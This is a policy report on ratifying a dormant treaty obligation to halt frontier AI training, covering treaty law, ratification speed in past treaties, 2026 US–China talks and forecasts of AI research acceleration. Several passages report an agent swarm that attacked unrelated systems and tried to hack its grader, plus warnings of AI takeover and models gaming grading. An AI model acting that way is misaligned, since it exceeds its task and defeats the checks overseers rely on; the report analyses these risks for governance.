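# Ratifying an AI Training Halt Before It Is Needed: How a Dormant Treaty Obligation Is Made Binding, Kept Ready and Switched On

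## What it means to ratify an obligation that does nothing yet

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Most treaties require something of their parties from the day they take effect, such as destroying a stockpile or lowering a tariff. Some also contain dormant obligations, which are binding from that day but require no action until a stated event occurs. A well-known example is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which commits each NATO member to assist any other that comes under armed attack. It has been in force since 1949 and was first invoked in 2001, after the attacks of 11 September.

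Under some proposals for a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), states would agree now to halt frontier training later, if agreed signs appear that people are close to losing control of AI systems. Frontier training means the training runs that produce the most capable models of their day. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. The trigger is the event or official finding that turns the dormant obligation into a duty to act. Activation is the moment when someone with authority declares the trigger met and the duty to halt begins.

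Governments have reason to agree early because treaties take a long time to make and AI training may move quickly. A government that waited for warning signs would have to negotiate a text, win a vote in its legislature, write a statute and find inspectors while the training it feared continued. No treaty of this kind is known to be in force, so most of the evidence on whether one could work comes from other fields of law.

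### From negotiation to performance

The general rules on how treaties come to bind states are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, in effect a treaty about treaties. (The United States signed it and never ratified it, though it accepts much of the content as customary law.)

Negotiators first agree on a text and then adopt it, which fixes the wording but binds no state. At a large conference, adoption takes a two-thirds vote unless the delegates choose another rule. Signature usually follows. Where a treaty needs ratification, signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify, and the state can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. The duty would be even weaker for a halt treaty, because a signatory that carried on training as before would hardly be defeating a halt whose trigger had not been met.

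Domestic approval comes next, and each country follows its own constitution. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and the president then decides whether to ratify. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on the ratification of important treaties. Ratification itself is the later, international act by which a state consents to be bound, although news reports often use the word for the Senate's vote. A state ratifies by giving a signed document to the other party or to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records.

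A ratified treaty may not bind anyone yet, because it must first enter into force. The condition for this is typically a set number of ratifications or ratification by particular states. If the text sets no condition, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. Once the treaty is in force, the parties must carry it out in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to.

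A dormant obligation belongs to this last stage. The treaty is in force and its other provisions may already apply, but the duty to halt training has not yet been triggered. Once it is, a government that has ratified the treaty can refuse to halt only by breaching it or by withdrawing under its terms, whereas a government that has only signed a treaty can refuse without breaching any obligation. Until then, the two situations look much the same from the outside, because the data centres keep running in both.

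A dormant obligation also differs from a framework convention, such as the UN climate convention. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a framework convention for AI. The parties to a framework convention first accept loosely specified duties, then fill them in through protocols. Each protocol is a further treaty that states must negotiate and join separately. If a framework convention left the halt to a protocol, states would still have to go through those steps before the halt could bind them, which is the delay a dormant obligation is meant to avoid.

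### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The question arose from a treaty proposal that Otto Barten published in TIME in November 2024. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to reduce risks to human survival by informing public debate. The proposal built on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in *Science* earlier that year. These are promises that take effect if specified dangerous capabilities appear in a frontier system. Under Barten's treaty, the signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to loss of control.

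Barten left the question of how close is too close to the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. Narrow systems for a single task, such as climate modelling, could continue. General systems could too, if the developer showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, or one chance in 50,000. Barten gave that as the level of risk society accepts for nuclear reactors.

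*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) later proposed a fuller and rather different version. It would set a threshold for compute, the processing power used in training, usually counted in operations. The safety institutes would examine models above the threshold during development, with access to their inner workings and at intervals the institutes approve. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, other malfunction or malicious use, the states parties must ensure that its development pauses. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike several rival proposals, this one does not exempt an international research laboratory.

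A drafter has to choose between the 2024 trigger, a judgement about how near the whole field is to danger that leads to a general halt on unsafe training, and the 2025 trigger, a finding about one model that pauses only that model. The second is much easier to operate and to defend in court, but it would not by itself stop a competitor's similar training run. Most of the 2025 treaty would also apply from the start, including audits, reports from cloud providers and checks on who their customers are. Only the pause would wait for the trigger. That is probably an advantage, since officials would already be using many of the treaty's procedures before they had to impose a pause.

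The trigger is underspecified. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet the pause follows when they determine that it does. This leaves unclear what happens when an institute is neither convinced nor able to prove danger, which may well be the usual case. In 2024 the UK institute warned that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. The paper also reports Luca Righetti's argument that a model with a worrying score on a capability test is not necessarily dangerous. The reactor comparison is also less firm than it sounds. The US nuclear regulator's goal for damage to a reactor core, which the 2025 paper cites, is less than one in 10,000 a year, five times looser than Barten's figure. Nobody has shown how to measure an AI system's risk precisely enough to apply either figure.

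It also matters whose finding counts. The 2024 article lists China among the countries with a safety institute, but the 2025 paper reports that China had no official one, only five institutions that together did similar work. The paper also reports that an institute may be able to run its most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction. If so, a finding that stops an American or Chinese company would have to come from an agency in that company's own country, and each government would in effect control whether its own halt began. The paper proposes that institutes recognise one another's results, which helps with trust but not when an institute issues no finding.

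The proposal says almost nothing about ratification or domestic law. Both versions say that the United States and China must be in the treaty, but neither makes this a condition of entry into force or considers whether states might apply the treaty before it enters into force. The 2025 paper mentions ratification mainly as a reason other scholars think treaties are unrealistic in the near term. A single line on domestic enforcement leaves the states parties with ultimate responsibility for pausing development. The paper does not say which statute an official would use to order a company to stop, or how a pause would end. These are fair omissions in a policy proposal, but settling these questions is most of the work of putting such a treaty into effect.

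### Treaties that prohibit at once

Other proposals would restrict AI development without requiring a later trigger. The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that pauses development globally. Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would forbid all training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, without requiring a finding of danger. The draft superintelligence treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, would also restrict training from the outset.

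Barten opposes an immediate pause on political grounds, because many people will not accept the burden now for a danger that may be years away. A conditional treaty lets governments that disagree about timing sign the same text, because the sceptical ones expect the halt never to take effect. The obvious worry is that it also lets every country keep training more powerful systems until they are close to dangerous, and relies on them all to stop at that point.

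A less obvious difference, but a more important one for drafters, is that a party's failure to implement a dormant duty can go unnoticed. Under an immediate ban, if a party has passed no statute or hired no inspectors, prohibited training continues and the other parties can complain within the year. But a state can ratify a dormant duty, do nothing else, and appear to comply perfectly until the day of activation.

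### Four kinds of readiness

Suppose the trigger is met while a company is several weeks into a large training run at a rented data centre. Four things must already be in place for the run to stop.

A state is obliged to halt only if it has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force. Otherwise it may still choose to halt, but it and its rivals have no duty to each other to do so, and each has a reason to wait for the others to halt first.

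Officials must also have the power under domestic law to give the order, because the treaty binds the state and not the company. In some countries, courts and officials can apply certain treaties directly (lawyers call these self-executing), but a duty to shut down a private business will usually need implementing legislation, a domestic law that gives officials their powers and companies their duties. Without such a law, officials can only ask the company to stop. The company can lawfully refuse, which leaves the state in breach of the treaty with no legal means of complying.

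Physical capacity is a separate problem, and it cannot be improvised in a week. Someone has to know where the training run is, get into the building or reach the people who control the chips, and be able to tell afterwards whether the work has stopped or only moved. Scholefield and colleagues rank four groups of checking methods from most to least feasible: customs and financial intelligence, remote sensing of data centres, inspections, and controls built into chips. Chip controls come last because they need more research and perhaps the refitting of hardware already in use.

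The last requirement is a procedure for declaring that the trigger has been met. It must include a named body, a standard of evidence, a voting rule or other means of deciding, and a way to notify every party of the decision. Without this procedure, the other three requirements go unused, however good they are.

A foreign ministry, a legislature, a regulator and a technical institute would have to supply these, and each could fail without the others noticing. They also affect the speed of a halt differently. The activation delay is the time from the first sign that would justify a halt until training stops. It includes the time needed to make the finding, complete the legal steps and carry out the physical steps. Ratifying early shortens only the legal part, and only if the statute is also ready. Whether the rest fits within the warning time, the period after that first sign when a halt would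 still help, depends on estimates that vary widely.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The Council of Europe adopted a binding framework convention on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The two states that any halt would need have so far agreed only to talk to each other.

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted as the summit closed that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The two governments then issued statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes. The statements match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The governments set up a channel for communicating about AI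 incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which is due to meet in November.

The channel is the part relevant to a halt, since a finding in one country is of little use if it cannot reach the other quickly. But it is only a line of communication. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, which is the whole content of the obligation in a halt treaty.

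When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result on television the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (Reuters, republished by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This limits how armed forces use AI but does not restrict training. A week later, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

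None of this is a treaty or commits either country to halt anything. It is unclear from public reporting whether the dialogue met in November as planned. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne lists import duties and a tariff truce as the unfinished business there.

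## How long ratification takes, in ordinary times and under crisis pressure

Early ratification is meant to remove the legal part of the activation delay, so a drafter needs to know how long that part usually takes. No government has ratified an AI halt, so the table uses other treaties. It shows the number of days from when each treaty opened for signature until it entered into force or, in the two NATO cases, until the new member joined. The last column shows roughly how long the negotiation beforehand took.

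| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Days | Negotiation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 26 Sep 1986 | 27 Oct 1986 | 31 | 4 weeks |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 66 | 8 years |
| UN Charter | 26 Jun 1945 | 24 Oct 1945 | 120 | 10 months |
| Paris Agreement | 22 Apr 2016 | 4 Nov 2016 | 196 | 4 years |
| Finland's accession to NATO | 5 Jul 2022 | 4 Apr 2023 | 273 | 7 weeks |
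| New START (US–Russia nuclear arms) | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 303 | 1 year |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 16 Sep 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | 473 | 9 months |
| Sweden's accession to NATO | 5 Jul 2022 | 7 Mar 2024 | 611 | 7 weeks |
| High Seas Agreement | 20 Sep 2023 | 17 Jan 2026 | 850 | nearly 20 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 1,567 | over 10 years |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 16 Mar 1998 | 16 Feb 2005 | 2,529 | nearly 3 years |
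| Council of Europe AI convention | 5 Sep 2024 | not in force | 778 by 23 Oct 2026 | 2 years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 24 Sep 1996 | not in force | over 10,800 by Jul 2026 | nearly 3 years |

The measured length of ratification can change a good deal with the starting date. Harvey (2016), in *Paris Agreement Enters Into Force*, counted 328 days for the Paris Agreement to enter into force, starting from its adoption in December 2015, four months before states could sign it.

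### The 1963 test ban

The most encouraging case for a halt treaty is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbade nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It bound the United States and its main rival, the Soviet Union, within 66 days of signature. Only those two states and the United Kingdom had to ratify it. The three had also been arguing about tests since 1955, and according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, those years greatly narrowed the disagreement. When negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963, they finished the text in ten days.

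They could do so because they had given up on inspections, which had repeatedly stalled the talks because Washington feared cheating and Moscow feared spying (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). In Moscow, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection. But he had already accepted a ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where each side could detect the other's explosions without on-site inspections.

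President Kennedy then campaigned hard for the treaty, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19, fifty days after it was signed. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he had promised an aggressive programme of underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The treaty cut fallout, which was its main purpose, but weapons development continued.

A halt treaty could offer AI companies a comparable concession, such as freedom to keep selling models they have already trained. But it could hardly drop inspections, because a training run produces no fallout to detect, and satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

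Kimball and Boese also describe an earlier halt that needed no ratification. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if talks began. The Soviet Union accepted, and for nearly three years the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out no full-scale tests. But the Soviet Union was free to resume testing, and did so in September 1961. The next year, the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests. Leaders who are already alarmed can evidently halt an activity within weeks by political agreement, but any of them can restart it just as fast.

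### After Chernobyl

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a clear example of lawmaking under crisis pressure. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the agency's governing board decided on 21 May to convene drafters. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and agreed on a text by consensus on 15 August. The convention entered into force 184 days after the explosion.

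The drafters had a good deal of existing guidance to work from. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) had come out the year before the accident, and guidelines on emergency assistance the year before that. The main duty was also easy to meet. A state with an accident that might spread radiation across a border must promptly tell the countries at risk and pass on what it knows. A ministry can do this without shutting down any companies.

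The convention also needed the consent of only three states, followed by a thirty-day wait, and a state could consent just by signing. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the opening day, so on 27 October the convention was in force for only those three countries. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the Soviet Union, where the accident had happened, joined 120 days after opening, China after 380 days, the United States after 755 and the United Kingdom after 1,263.

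The 31-day figure is incomplete as a precedent without those numbers. A halt treaty in force for three small countries would stop very little frontier training, and even after Chernobyl the United States took two years to accept a duty to notify other countries of nuclear accidents.

### The UN Charter and the Paris Agreement

The UN Charter was approved quickly even though it imposed grave duties. Governments signed it in June 1945, weeks after the war in Europe ended, and the US Senate approved it a month later by 89 votes to 2. The great powers had published a draft the previous autumn, so the San Francisco conference had a text to work from. The Charter postponed its most demanding military commitment, which was to put armed forces at the Security Council's disposal. Members were to negotiate special agreements for this later, but they never concluded any.

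The Paris Agreement had a much harder condition to meet than the nuclear accident convention, since at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of global emissions had to ratify it. *Paris Agreement on climate change to 'enter into force'* (Yeo, 2016) describes how countries met that condition. Small island states ratified on the first possible day. The United States and China, which together accounted for 38% of emissions, joined on 3 September 2016. India followed on 2 October, and the European Union, which many people had expected to be slow, fast-tracked its approval two days later.

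Leaders wanted the Paris Agreement in force before the United States voted on 8 November 2016, because Donald Trump had promised to leave it. Once it was in force, no party could complete a withdrawal for four years. Daily Maverick (2016) listed a possible Trump presidency among the reasons for the rush, along with the example set by the United States and China. The French think tank IDDRI also credits a diplomatic campaign by the Obama administration, which encouraged India and the EU to speed up when they saw others joining.

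The agreement took effect quickly partly because each country sets its own emissions target and President Obama took the view that he could join without a Senate vote. A duty to close down training at American companies would be much harder to adopt without one. Negotiators had not expected the agreement to take effect so early, and its detailed rules were still unfinished when it did. A halt treaty should avoid this problem, because states could otherwise have a binding duty to stop training and no working procedure for deciding when.

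### How holdouts set the pace

Finland and Sweden's accessions to NATO are close to a controlled experiment. Both countries applied on the same day in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the allies signed both accession protocols on 5 July. The obligations and the thirty governments that had to approve were the same, but Sweden joined 338 days after Finland.

Canada ratified on the day of signature, the US Senate voted 95 to 1 within a month, and 28 of the 30 allies had approved both countries by the end of September, less than three months after signature. Only Turkey and Hungary had not. Turkey wanted Sweden to act against Kurdish groups that it regards as terrorists, and linked its approval to buying American fighter aircraft. Hungary complained about Swedish criticism of its democracy. Both approved Finland the following spring but did not approve Sweden for almost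 another year, about seventeen months after the other 28 allies had finished.

A treaty that needs every party's ratification can be held up by any one of them, so the parties' average speed is a poor guide to when it will take effect. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has 179 ratifications but is still not in force, because nine of the 44 ratifications it requires are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia (CTBTO, 2026). A halt treaty that depended on the United States and China would have at least two potential holdouts, and each could raise many unrelated disputes, from chip exports to Taiwan.

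The opposite problem is that a treaty can take effect without the states it most needs. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) shows that ratification of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 2017, fell behind that of other weapons treaties only after about three and a half years. By then the treaty was in force, but no country with nuclear weapons had joined, and none has since.

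### The ordinary pace

Ratification is often slow even without a crisis or outright refusal. A minister can sign a treaty in an afternoon, but ratifying it can involve translation, legal review and a place on a parliament's timetable. The High Seas Agreement, which protects marine life in international waters, attracted 145 signatories. IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025) records that Palau ratified first, in January 2024, and that the sixtieth ratification came in September 2025. The treaty then required a further 120 days before it entered into force.

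Of the treaties in the table, the Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the closest to a halt treaty in what it requires, because it bans a whole class of weapons and subjects private plants to inspection. The United States signed on the first day, in January 1993, but the Senate did not consent until April 1997, five days before the convention took effect, and Congress did not pass the implementing statute until 1998. The process took this long even though the main American chemical industry association supported the convention. Its members made their money from other products and had little to lose from a ban on nerve gas. Russia ratified in November 1997.

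New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, needed only two ratifications and replaced a treaty that had just expired. It still took ten months. In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) attribute the Senate delay to a broad Republican political strategy that had little to do with the treaty's content. President Obama, like Kennedy before him, promised more money for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking votes.

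The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for rich countries and none for China or India. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished it, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The protocol entered into force in 2005, and only because Russia eventually joined.

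The one binding multilateral treaty on AI, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, is being ratified slowly. On 23 October 2026, its entry in the Dutch Treaty Database showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, twenty months after the convention opened for signature. The EU had an advantage because its AI Act was already law, and it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through that act. The United States and the United Kingdom signed on the first day but have not ratified.

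This case suggests that light duties alone are not enough to get a treaty ratified quickly. The convention gives its parties wide discretion over how to deal with private companies and does not require them to halt anything. No accident or deadline has pressed governments to ratify it.

### What the research finds

Case histories make it easy to pick whichever reason for a delay seems to fit. Haftel and Thompson tried to measure what slows ratification, using 2,595 bilateral investment treaties signed between 1959 and 2007. In these treaties, two countries promise to protect each other's investors. The texts are much alike, so differences in ratification speed should come mainly from the countries that sign them.

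The researchers measured the months from signature to entry into force. They then used event history analysis to estimate how features of the two countries changed the chance that a pending treaty would take effect at any given time. This method also includes treaties that were still pending when the data ended.

About half of the treaties entered into force within two years. A fifth were still not in force when the study ended, including one between France and Chad from 1960. Brazil had signed fourteen and ratified none. American negotiators told the researchers that they would not start negotiating a treaty they did not expect to see ratified, so failures usually surprised the negotiators.

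Formal approval rules had one of the clearest effects on how long ratification took. Haftel and Thompson scored each country from 0, where the legislature has no vote, to 3, where ratification needs a supermajority. They gave each pair of countries the score of the one with the harder procedure. Their model predicts that almost all treaties between pairs scoring 0 will be in force within five years, compared with about half at a score of 2, where both chambers must approve by simple majority. Any pair that includes the United States scores 3.

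Treaties also took longer where more parties, courts or regional governments could block a policy, though this mattered less than the formal rules. Allies ratified faster than other pairs, as did countries that vote alike at the United Nations. In the model, the most like-minded pairs finish within 20 months, while pairs well below average in like-mindedness take about 40. By these measures, almost all the factors would slow ratification of a treaty between the United States and China.

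The model's predictions are better for comparing countries than for forecasting a date. It predicts that about 50% of treaties will be in force within five years where leaders face few political constraints and 25% where they face many, but in the raw data the overall share was roughly 70%. Individual cases can also contradict the pattern. The United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992, and the US Senate approved it quickly despite needing a two-thirds vote. The Russian parliament never approved it, partly because the oil lobby opposed letting in foreign competitors.

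Businesses generally like investment treaties, so a treaty that restrains an industry would probably take longer to ratify. Haftel and Thompson suspect that ratification is slower when agreements require large changes or badly hurt organised interests, but they could not test this because the treaties in their data were so similar.

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, followed about 160 countries' decisions on 220 environmental treaties, year by year from 1950 to 2000. They classed each treaty as "hard" or "soft" according to whether it had precise targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. Countries were less likely to ratify hard treaties, and less likely to ratify any treaty if their constitution required a supermajority.

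A halt treaty with a compute threshold, inspectors and an arbitration clause would be demanding on every count. But negotiators decide how demanding to make a treaty partly by guessing what legislatures will accept, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in ratification time comes from the wording itself.

Pressure from other countries can speed up ratification. *Drivers of ratification rates in global biodiversity governance* found that peer pressure was associated with faster ratification of the UN biodiversity convention, and the ratification of the Paris Agreement after September 2016 fits that pattern.

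### Two biases in the record

Treaties agreed quickly often require little, so a list of them makes crisis lawmaking look better than it is. The nuclear accident convention made notification voluntary for accidents involving nuclear weapons, and India, Mauritius and Saudi Arabia complained about this when they joined. Many parties, including China and the Soviet Union, also opted out of its binding procedures for disputes. The test ban moved nuclear testing underground, where it continued for three more decades. Governments under pressure have repeatedly sped up agreement by dropping whatever was holding it up. In a treaty to halt AI training, they would probably drop inspections, coverage of military models and any power for another country to trigger the halt, which are the provisions a serious treaty would need most.

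The second bias comes from counting from signature, when most of the work is already done. UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) puts the talks before that agreement at nearly two decades, about eight times as long as its ratification. The test ban's 66 days followed eight years of diplomacy. Counted from the first formal talks, the test ban drops from second place in the table to well behind the Kyoto Protocol.

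Negotiation is also the stage that a crisis can shorten most. The accident convention took experts four weeks, and the NATO protocols took seven. In both cases, though, the drafters had a model to follow. The drafters of a halt treaty would have to agree on what counts as approaching loss of control, and there is no standard text for that.

### What to expect for a costly duty on a leading industry

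Training new models is the main business of the companies that a halt would affect. They have far more to lose than chemical manufacturers did in the 1990s, so ratification may take longer than it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Kyoto is a closer match politically, since senators were being asked to accept an economic cost while a rival bore none. A halt treaty that also binds China would remove the objection about a rival, but the objection to the economic cost would remain, and there would be new doubts about whether China was complying.

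The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a costly duty can be ratified faster. It set dates and percentages for deep cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and it entered into force in under sixteen months. But DuPont, the largest producer, had supported international limits since 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. A company ordered to stop frontier training would have no obvious substitute to sell other than its existing models.

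In ordinary times, it seems fair to plan on two to five years from signature to entry into force for a treaty that needs both the United States and China, plus the time to negotiate it. There is also a substantial chance that one of them would never ratify. In a crisis, with a finished text and both leaders pushing for it, two to four months would match the test ban and the UN Charter. Any faster plan would rely on governments setting a record on one of the hardest subjects they have attempted. Even then, companies might still be able to refuse to comply until legislatures passed the necessary statutes.

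The dormant form should make ratification somewhat easier. A senator may be more willing to accept a halt that might never happen than one that starts next month, and companies may fight it less. Companies will still take it seriously, because investors will know a halt is possible and because the audits and reporting in a proposal like Scholefield and colleagues' would apply from the first day. The best time to seek consent may be shortly after a frightening incident that falls short of the trigger, when legislators are worried and training can still legally continue. Drafters would need to have the text ready by then.

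## How much warning there might be, and what fits inside it

Whether two to four months is a fast or a hopeless pace for ratification depends on how soon danger follows the first sign of it. A halt works only if:

*time for the finding + time for the legal steps + time for the physical steps < warning time*

The left side is the activation delay. The sum assumes that each step starts only after the one before it ends. If officials can carry out two steps at once, only the longer one counts toward the delay.

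The right side is harder to estimate, partly because forecasters rarely try. They usually estimate the time from today until the danger arrives. Warning time starts later, when a sign appears that officials recognise and can act on. If the danger is three years away and the first such sign appears in 33 months, the warning time is three months. A treaty's trigger helps determine which sign marks the start of warning time, though the treaty cannot change when the danger arrives.

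### How soon danger might come

One of the shortest estimates comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was reacting to an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for the figure. He asks for slower development, not a halt, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

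Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a longer window in Toronto in November 2026. According to Forbes Australia, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. On his estimate, a takeover could come at any point in those three years, including the dates that worry Amodei.

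OpenAI has published a target date for automating its own research, but no date by which it expects AI to become dangerous. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents working unaided had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

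These figures matter for warning time because AI that does AI research can speed up its own improvement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that AI systems could produce substantially superhuman AI "in months or a few years" once they run the research.

### Evidence that progress is accelerating

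The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

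Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

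METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment on the same question, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, so it is weak evidence about research as a whole.

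The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's assessment to revise its predictions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the use of AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even with the most aggressive version of its model, the group had put the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 at less than 4%. The update also estimated when a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human team and no AI, a milestone it calls the superhuman AI researcher.

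| Method | Predicted date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that show a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extrapolating "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the research speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
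| Extrapolating researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Several of the methods rely on the same few months of data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

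### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long a human expert takes, not how long the AI works. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, fits a curve to each model's success rate, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

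By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided new measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

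A steady doubling in the length of tasks AI systems can complete may not mean steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's new tests included some that depend more on judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

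### The case for slower progress

AI models' weak judgement is one of the better reasons to expect more time. Choosing a research direction is hard to grade automatically, so developers cannot train it as easily as coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

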